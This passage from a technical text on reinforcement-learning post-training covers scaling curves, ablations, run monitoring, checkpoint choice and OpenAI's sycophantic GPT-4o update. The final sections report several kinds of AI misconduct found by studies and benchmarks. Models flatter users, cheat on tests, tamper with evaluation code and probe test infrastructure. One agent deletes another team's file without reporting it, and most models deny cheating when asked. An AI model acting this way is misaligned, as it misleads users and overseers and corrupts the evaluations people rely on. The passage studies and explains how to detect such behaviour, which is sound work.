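Running more seeds can't resolve disagreements between teams that used different models, data or budgets. In *Tricks or Traps?*, for example, the best way to average the loss depended on whether the starting model had already been through post-training. A new method can also look good because the baseline was poorly tuned, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Arctic-SWE*. Budgets matter because a recipe that learns quickly at first may level off at a lower score.

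### ScaleRL

To compare recipes across budgets, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to each run. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8B model on mathematics with automatically checked answers. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 responses to each. The curve is

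$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, $A$ was 0.61, $B$ was 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours. If the starting pass rate were 0.30, the model would reach 0.455 after 2,542 GPU-hours, 0.58 after 8,000 and 0.60 after 16,000. The first 8,000 GPU-hours produce 90 percent of the possible gain, and the next 8,000 add only 7 percent.

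Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 responses raised the ceiling to 0.645 but moved the midpoint to 10,909 hours. With the same starting pass rate, the larger batch would reach only 0.43 after 8,000 hours and would overtake the smaller one just before 40,000. A short trial would therefore favor the smaller batch, despite its lower ceiling. Raising the limit on response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens had almost the same effect on the curve. Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, had a ceiling of 0.71 and needed only a sixth of the 8B model's reinforcement learning compute to outperform it.

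The team's main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the 8B model and the large batch. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and later measurements stayed close to that curve. The usual alternative, a power law, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, but the run levelled off near 0.65.

This test was less demanding than it sounds, because with a starting pass rate of 0.30, the curve predicts a rise of only 0.016 over the second half of the run. That is within the ±0.02 error margin the team estimated for $A$ from three runs of ScaleRL. The result still shows that the recipe stayed stable and that the pass rate levelled off about where the fit predicted.

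### What leave-one-out tests can show

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes one at a time on a baseline similar to GRPO, mostly in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it considerably. So did leaving out groups with identical rewards and permanently removing prompts once the policy solved them at least 90 percent of the time. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all gave similar results. Each ceiling is extrapolated from a three-parameter curve fitted to probably fewer than 20 measurements.

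The team then combined the best options and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were now within the margin of ±0.02, even without the 32-bit output layer. CISPO and DAPO reached similar ceilings, but CISPO was more efficient, with a $B$ of 2.01 compared with 1.77 for DAPO. If the midpoints were equal, DAPO would need 16 percent more compute to reach 90 percent of its gain. The error in $B$ is hard to estimate. When the team refitted the 100,000-hour run over different ranges of compute, $B$ varied between 1.56 and 1.70.

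A leave-one-out test measures what a component adds when all the others are present. A component that adds nothing in this test may still be useful, because another component may prevent the same failure. Suppose either of two fixes raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and using both raises it no further. Removing one from the full recipe changes nothing, but removing both lowers the ceiling by 0.09. Adding a fix to a weak baseline has the opposite bias, because it gives the fix full credit for solving a problem that another component would also have solved.

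This probably explains the two results on precision. According to Khatri and colleagues, 32-bit output helps GRPO and DAPO losses a lot because it reduces numerical instability, and the full recipe uses CISPO, which is more robust. On Scout, the higher precision improved results even in the full recipe, so the 8B result doesn't justify leaving it out.

Leave-one-out tests also don't show how much tuning a component needs. DAPO's ceiling depended on its upper clipping limit, while CISPO worked about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO worked with different limits as long as they were the right order of magnitude, but some runs diverged. On Scout, restarting from a stable checkpoint didn't help.

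### Ablations from 2026

For *NebulaExp-8B*, a team at ZTE trained an 8B model on automatically checked mathematics, code and instruction following, and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks. The baseline scored 60.24. Removing the KL penalty gave 60.07, and taking only one update per batch gave 59.65. Increasing the group from 5 to 10 rollouts raised the score to 61.11 but took 1.7 times as long. The team doesn't report repeated runs, so most of these differences could be noise. More than half of the gain from larger groups came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

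Two of these results seem to contradict other studies, but the experiments changed different things. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per prompt had little effect when the total number of rollouts stayed fixed, whereas ZTE doubled the total when it used larger groups. ZTE's run with one update per batch made only a quarter as many updates as the baseline. Hu and colleagues kept the number of updates equal in the experiment described earlier, and fresh data gave better results.

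*Arctic-SWE*, from Snowflake and several universities, covers agents that repair software and earn a reward when their changes pass the tests. The team trained a 4B model and changed one setting per run. The scores below are success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, averaged over the checkpoints that both runs in each comparison reached.

| Choice in the recipe | Alternative | Recipe | Alternative |
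| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| drop tokens with a ratio above 2 | cap their weight at 2 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| allow rollouts up to 8 updates old | up to 4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| average the loss per token | per response | 52.6 | 49.2 |
| don't divide by the standard deviation | divide | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| no length penalty | penalize input and turns | 51.9 | 45.4 |
| no length penalty | also penalize output | 51.9 | 42.6 |

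Differences below about 2 points are within the variation between runs of the same recipe. Only per-response averaging and the length penalties clearly did harm here. Average scores can hide changes during training. The length penalties raised the early peak to 60 percent, but the score had fallen to 20 percent by update 350.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose a way to test a whole recipe with less compute, by using it to train a policy for a long time on a small set of solvable tasks and checking whether the policy masters them. If a policy learns a share $g$ of the unsolved tasks in each pass and forgets a share $d$ of the solved ones, its success rate settles at $g/(g+d)$. For example, a policy that learns 9 percent and forgets 1 percent settles at 90 percent. On 160 tasks, two public recipes reached about 70 percent and then became unstable. The team's full recipe, with stricter rewards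 and better agreement between the sampling and training software, reached 95.8 percent.

Xiaomi scaled up to very large batches in *MiMo-V2.6* but, unlike Khatri and colleagues, did not report a comparison of batch sizes. In preliminary experiments, the optimizer AdamW became less efficient as batches grew, so Xiaomi switched to a variant of the Muon optimizer. The two runs cost $2.6 million and $0.9 million. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

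Xiaomi compared runs with and without a frozen expert router. With a trainable router, the share of nearly unused experts rose from 0.5 to 22 percent within 20 steps. Restoring the original router weights fixed the imbalance and left benchmark scores unchanged, so freezing the router kept computation balanced but did not immediately improve accuracy.

The following table compares the four studies, all of which relied mainly on automatic checks. A dash means no relevant comparison.

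| Choice | Khatri and colleagues | *NebulaExp-8B* | *Arctic-SWE* | *MiMo-V2.6* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| leave out uninformative prompts or groups | higher ceiling in early test | +0.35 points | used | used | agreement |
| rollouts up to 8 updates old | 4 and 8 equal | – | 4 and 8 equal | uses 4 | agreement |
| KL penalty | not used | 0.2 points | not used | not used | noise |
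| divide by the group's standard deviation | little difference | – | 1.7 points worse, unstable late | – | mostly noise |
| 32-bit output layer | large effect early, small in full 8B recipe | – | used | – | depends on the recipe |
| loss averaging | per prompt best in early test | – | per token beats per response | per prompt | per token or per prompt still open |
| length penalty | no better than forced endings | – | harmful | reported as helpful | disagreement |

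Differences in design may explain the disagreement over length penalties. Xiaomi penalizes only successful responses that are long compared with other successes on the same prompt, and only if the policy solves the prompt often enough. Snowflake's penalties counted input tokens and turns, so they may have discouraged the agent from inspecting the code.

### A saturating curve or a straight line

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the saturating curve with a simpler formula, $R(C) = R_0 + b\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to $R$. They used GRPO to train a 14B Qwen model on mathematics, with and without some coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

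Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as the saturating curve predicted. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that, for a simplified policy, both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range.

ScaleRL's numbers show why extrapolation is risky. Around the midpoint of its curve, doubling the compute adds 32 percent of the total gain, but going from 8,000 to 16,000 hours adds only 7 percent. An engineer who has seen only the steep part can't reliably estimate the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues had only one run for each dataset, so they can't establish which formula is generally better. Their predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

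### Data and the starting model

Some of the same studies suggest that these details matter less than the data and the starting model. In *NebulaExp-8B*, the model scored an average of 5.98 points higher after supervised fine-tuning than Qwen's own non-reasoning model of the same size, and reinforcement learning added only 0.86 points. In one experiment, removing the 7.1 percent of fine-tuning examples that failed answer checks raised the AIME 2025 score from 22.1 to 29.2 and the AIME 2024 score from 28.8 to 32.5. The team therefore considers correct data more important than the sampling strategy.

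Errors in the tests that determine the reward can matter too. *Arctic-SWE* used a language model to write plausible but wrong fixes for 17,861 tasks that had passed standard validation. On nearly a third of the tasks, a wrong fix earned full reward. The tests for 4,889 of these tasks were then strengthened, and separate policies were trained on the same tasks with the old and new tests. The policy trained with the new tests scored 59.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5 percent through step 350, although it seemed to master more of its training tasks.

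A comparison with another project, FrogNano, also suggests that the recipe matters. FrogNano reached 61.5 percent on the same benchmark by generating new tasks during training, but only 48 to 53 percent when it used its recipe on existing tasks. Arctic-SWE reached 62.0 percent with the same 4B model, existing data and about a sixth as many rollouts. The two projects also used different task sets and agent software, so the recipe may not explain the whole difference.

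Snowflake's curated data then raised the score to 65.0 percent, but the team also changed some settings. The gain did not carry over to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the score stayed at 38.3 percent on one version and fell from 60.5 to 59.7 percent on another. SWE-bench Pro is the better test because the team used SWE-bench Verified to select checkpoints.

Changing the starting model can reverse a result. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. With Snowflake's curated data, a 4B model got worse at tasks it had mastered and was no longer trained on. Its success rate on a sample of these tasks fell from about 95 to 85 percent between steps 350 and 500, while a 9B model trained with the same data and settings stayed at about 97 percent.

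*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learn mathematics more efficiently, but with diminishing returns. At equal compute, a 32B model initially outperformed a 72B one because the smaller model could train for more steps.

These findings are compatible. A poor recipe can make a run collapse, and better data won't necessarily prevent that. Among stable recipes, many settings have effects too small to distinguish from noise, so a team often gains more by checking its answers and tests or trying another starting model.

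### Predicting quality with learned rewards

Compute-scaling curves predict scores on problems with checkable answers. Their main limit is that they don't predict whether people will find the model helpful, clear or pleasant to use. They can be incomplete even for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues found that small-batch runs stopped improving on other benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out problems from the training dataset kept rising.

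Comparable studies with reward models cover only parts of the problem. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that a reward model's validation loss falls predictably with its size and training compute. This relationship can help a team plan its reward model, but it does not predict the quality of a policy trained with that model.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, kept total compute roughly fixed and varied the share used for policy updates. Their models solved math problems, with rewards from either rules or a model that scored each reasoning step. With a 3B policy, using about 72 percent of the compute for updates gave the highest training reward for most rule-based rewards. For the learned reward, the best share was only 44 percent, partly because scoring also used compute. The best share also depended on the evaluation: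 final answers were usually most accurate with more updates, while a separate judge's scores for reasoning quality were highest with a middle amount. These percentages aren't reliable targets, because the differences were small and the experiments used few seeds.

The closest counterpart to ScaleRL is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against reward models that generate their judgements as text. A separate learned judge measured quality. When the reward model generated reasoning before its verdict, the 8B policy reached the highest quality but began to decline around step 130. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the smaller ones peaked near the end of the recorded training. ScaleRL's curve rises towards a ceiling and cannot fall, so fitting it to the first 130 steps of the 8B run would predict further improvement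 just as quality began to decline.

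## Monitoring a run and judging the finished model

A team has to notice when a training run goes wrong and decide which saved model, if any, to release. Both jobs are harder with a learned reward, because the most prominent curve plots the score that the policy is trained to raise, and that score can rise without the answers improving. With a reliable automatic check, a rising curve at least means that more answers pass.

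### What to log

A useful log contains:

- each reward separately, as the raw score from the reward model or checker, before the code scales it or subtracts a penalty;
- the KL divergence from the reference model, per response and per token;
- entropy, and the share of groups with identical rewards;
- response length, and the share of responses that hit the length limit;
- the importance ratios, including the largest and smallest in each batch, and the share that the update clips;
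- the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient;
- responses to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint, for people to read.

A reviewer who reads 50 random responses has a 60 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 percent of responses. Reviewers should therefore also read the highest-scoring responses, since training makes those more common.

Lambert gives rough ranges for a healthy run. The KL divergence rises gradually to between 2 and 5, the update clips 5 to 30 percent of tokens, and entropy falls slowly. A divergence above 10 or a clipped share above 50 percent is a bad sign. Lambert calls these ranges illustrative, and some successful runs fall outside them, so an earlier good run of the same recipe is a better standard. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 when training a model to write positive-sounding text, and Hugging Face's reproduction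 of that work clipped at most 2 percent of ratios.

Lambert also expects the policy loss to fall, but in GRPO the loss is a poor measure of progress. The advantages in a group sum to zero and the ratios start at 1, so the policy term is zero on the first update from each batch, however good the policy is. If the KL penalty is part of the loss, the total loss rises as the policy moves away from the reference model.

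| Pattern | Likely cause | First check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, length and KL all climb | the reward model favors long answers | a separate judge's win rate at equal length |
| Total reward rises while one component falls | conflicting rewards | each raw score and its spread within groups |
| Reward jumps within a few steps | a loophole in the reward | the highest-scoring responses after the jump |
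| Reward flat, KL near zero | frozen weights or tied groups | whether an update changes the weights |
| KL above zero before the first update | wrong reference model, dropout or temperature | two passes over the same text |
| Ratios stay at 1 through several updates per batch | stale probabilities in place of current ones | which probabilities the code recomputes |
| Ratios far from 1 on a fresh batch | engine mismatch | both programs' probabilities for the same weights |
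| More responses hit the length limit | repetition, a lost end marker or a low limit | a few dozen of those responses |
| Entropy drops fast and reward stalls | entropy collapse | sampler settings and share of tied groups |
| Gradient norm spikes | a faulty score or a few huge ratios | the extreme scores and ratios in that batch |
| Reward fluctuates without a trend | too few rollouts per update | a short run with a larger batch |

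### A run in which everything climbs

The first pattern in the table is the easiest to mistake for success. In this invented example, a team trains an assistant with $\beta = 0.02$ against a reward model. A separate judge compares each checkpoint with the starting model on 500 prompts.

| Step | Reward score | KL | Length in tokens | Hit the limit | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
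| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 200 | 1% | – | – |
| 200 | 0.8 | 4 | 240 | 1% | 60% | 58% |
| 400 | 1.3 | 9 | 310 | 2% | 63% | 57% |
| 600 | 1.7 | 16 | 420 | 5% | 60% | 50% |
| 800 | 2.0 | 26 | 560 | 12% | 55% | 41% |

The team first checks whether the optimizer is working. The reward minus the KL penalty is 0.72, 1.12, 1.38 and 1.48 at the four checkpoints, so the objective is still improving. This suggests that the problem is in the reward rather than the update.

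Longer responses raise the KL divergence even if the policy's word choice is no more unusual than before. At the divergence per token measured at step 200, a 560-token response would have a total divergence of about 9. The measured value is 26, so the policy's word choice has also drifted much further.

To estimate how much of the reward comes from length, the team scores many responses from the starting model. Among responses to the same prompt, the score rises by 0.3 for every 100 extra tokens. At that rate, the 110 tokens added by step 400 account for 0.33 of the 1.3 points gained. The 250 tokens added after step 400 account for 0.75 points, which is more than the whole gain of 0.7. But this correlation doesn't show that the reward model favors length itself, because longer answers may be better. To test this, the team pads some responses with repetition and scores them again. If the scores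 rise, the reward model is rewarding length itself.

The last column of the table comes from fitting the judge's verdicts to

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(a + b\,\log\frac{L}{L_0}\Big)$$

where $L$ and $L_0$ are the lengths of the new and old responses. At equal length the logarithm is zero, so the win rate is $\sigma(a)$. With $b = 0.55$, the 60 percent at step 600 corresponds to $a = 0$, an even contest. (The correction can go too far, since some questions need a long answer.)

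With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the judge's results at equal length don't show whether step 200 or step 400 is better. The team would do well to keep the model from step 200, which has drifted less, and expand the reward model's data with comparisons in which the shorter response is better. Raising $\beta$ would probably only delay the over-optimization.

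### The reversed reward

A bug can produce curves that look even better. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce the text that humans would rate lowest. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

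Reversing the whole effective reward would normally have turned the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting, and the text would have become gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled for that term, so the policy maximized

$$-\,r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and stayed fluent. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any labeler should be able to stop a run, as workers on Toyota's assembly line can by pulling a cord.

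On a plot, the reversed reward would have risen smoothly, because the optimizer raises whatever number the code computes, while the raw score would have fallen from the start. Milder bugs are harder to see because the policy still learns, but less well. Lambert lists several, such as including the prompt's tokens in the loss or attaching the reward to the wrong token.

Small tests, which take minutes, catch most of these bugs:

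- Send one clearly good and one clearly bad response through the full reward code and make one small update. The gap between their log-probabilities should move in favor of the good one. This test would have caught the reversed reward.
- Set the task reward to zero and train a policy that has already drifted. The KL divergence should fall. The test also exposes a penalty whose gradient averages zero, like the $K_1$ estimate in the loss.
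- Before any update, check that the divergence is zero and every ratio is 1.
- Compute a text's token probabilities alone and in a padded batch. They should agree apart from rounding.
- Count the tokens that enter the loss. The number should equal the number of response tokens.
- Train on a reward that a line of code can compute, such as whether a response contains a certain word.

An ordinary reward curve can't show how far a policy is from the best possible reward. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that gap in a larger test, using a realistic task with a known reward. They trained a small policy on the output of a sentiment classifier and estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by reweighting samples from the starting model. After 2 million rollouts, the policy was still well below that optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap.

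Another option is to reproduce a trusted program's learning curves, as Huang and colleagues did with OpenAI's 2019 code. Nearly identical curves are good evidence that two programs do the same thing, but both can contain the same mistake. Huang and colleagues note a probable bug in how OpenAI's code shuffles its data.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A held-out reward model, trained on different comparisons and preferably built on a different base model, can serve as the separate judge, and it takes little enough compute to score every checkpoint. But if the same labelers produced both sets of comparisons, the two reward models probably share the labelers' biases.

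Human judges are noisy as well as biased. When members of Ziegler's team chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time and with the hired labelers 46 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce agreement 25 percent of the time.

That paper also shows how a trivial baseline can test the judges. The hired labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84 percent of the time, but that is no evidence of skill at summarizing, because they preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary 89 percent of the time. They also preferred those three sentences to the model's summary 60 percent of the time. Copying from the articles did make the model's summaries more accurate. Of the 30 that the team checked, 29 were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained only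 on examples.

Model judges are cheaper than human judges, and the engineer can show them each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first response. Model judges often favor long answers, so comparing responses of equal length matters here too. People should judge a sample of the same pairs to check that their verdicts agree with the model's.

The highest score among many checkpoints also tends to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on a fresh set of prompts gives an unbiased score.

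The candidate then has to repeat the tests that the starting model passed, including translation, languages other than English, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ending a response properly. Comparing answers one by one is more informative than comparing averages, because a score that stays at 70 percent on 1,000 questions could hide 50 newly solved and 50 newly failed.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

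OpenAI had most of these checks in place in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update reached users despite these checks.

OpenAI usually tested changes to training separately and then combined the promising ones into a single model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad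 effect.

OpenAI doesn't say how it weighted the rewards, but an added reward can make flattery score higher overall. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a reward based on user ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The sum then favors flattery by half a point, even though the primary reward hasn't changed.

Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It had to weigh the concerns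 of a few testers against the favorable results, and it decided to launch the model.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had rewarded the policy for the same kind of rating. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. The test could detect a model that users disliked immediately, but not one that gave them bad answers they liked.

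The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. Previously, the tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company also added sycophancy tests, promised to give interactive testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models before general release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would announce even subtle changes from then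 on.

OpenAI is candid about the decision but gives less information about the cause. It doesn't report a training run without the ratings reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

### Testing for flattery and cheating

A flattery test needs pairs of prompts that differ only in what the user wants to hear. The engineer can ask for an opinion of a poem, presenting it once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. The engineer can also object to correct answers and count how often the model gives in. Running a few hundred such pairs on the old and new models would probably have revealed the change in GPT-4o.

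Tests for cheating offer the model a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) let agents skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby metadata or tamper with the code that evaluates them. Some tasks should be very hard, because models may cheat more severely when they are stuck (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Impossible tasks are especially useful, since any pass must be a cheat.

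*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods of detecting cheating on programming tasks and checked them against human review. A language model acting as judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Held-out tests improved detection only slightly, probably because honest mistakes fail them too. Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

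Cheating also distorts the ability scores used in release decisions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1 percent.

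Stricter instructions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed by cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under at least one of the instructions than without any. Some of those four increases may be due to chance, because each model had only 23 attempts per prompt, so a single attempt changes its rate by more than 4 percentage points.

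OpenAI's later experience suggests that noticing a change isn't enough to recognize that it matters. Its check for verbal tics after GPT-5.1 found more mentions of goblins, but the increase didn't look alarming. Reading the model's reasoning also has limits. Under Google's accidental penalty, mentions of shortcuts fell faster than actual shortcuts.

### How widely finished models differ

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker shows how much released models differ in cheating. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that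 another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so neighboring models may be ranked in the wrong order. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

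An engineer can't tell from these numbers which training choice prevents cheating. The models differ in pretraining data, size, fine-tuning examples, rewards, the quality of the automatic checks and much else, and developers publish little of this. Even between two Anthropic models, the rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5, but many things may have changed between the two. To credit one choice, an engineer would need to compare two sets of runs that start from the same model and differ only in that choice, with several seeds in each set.

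How often a model cheats also depends on its situation. In experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The share that cheated was 33 percent when the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 94 percent after agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34 percent after they saw one that an AI reviewer had rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record, at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen none. A team therefore has to test agents in groups if it plans to deploy them that way.
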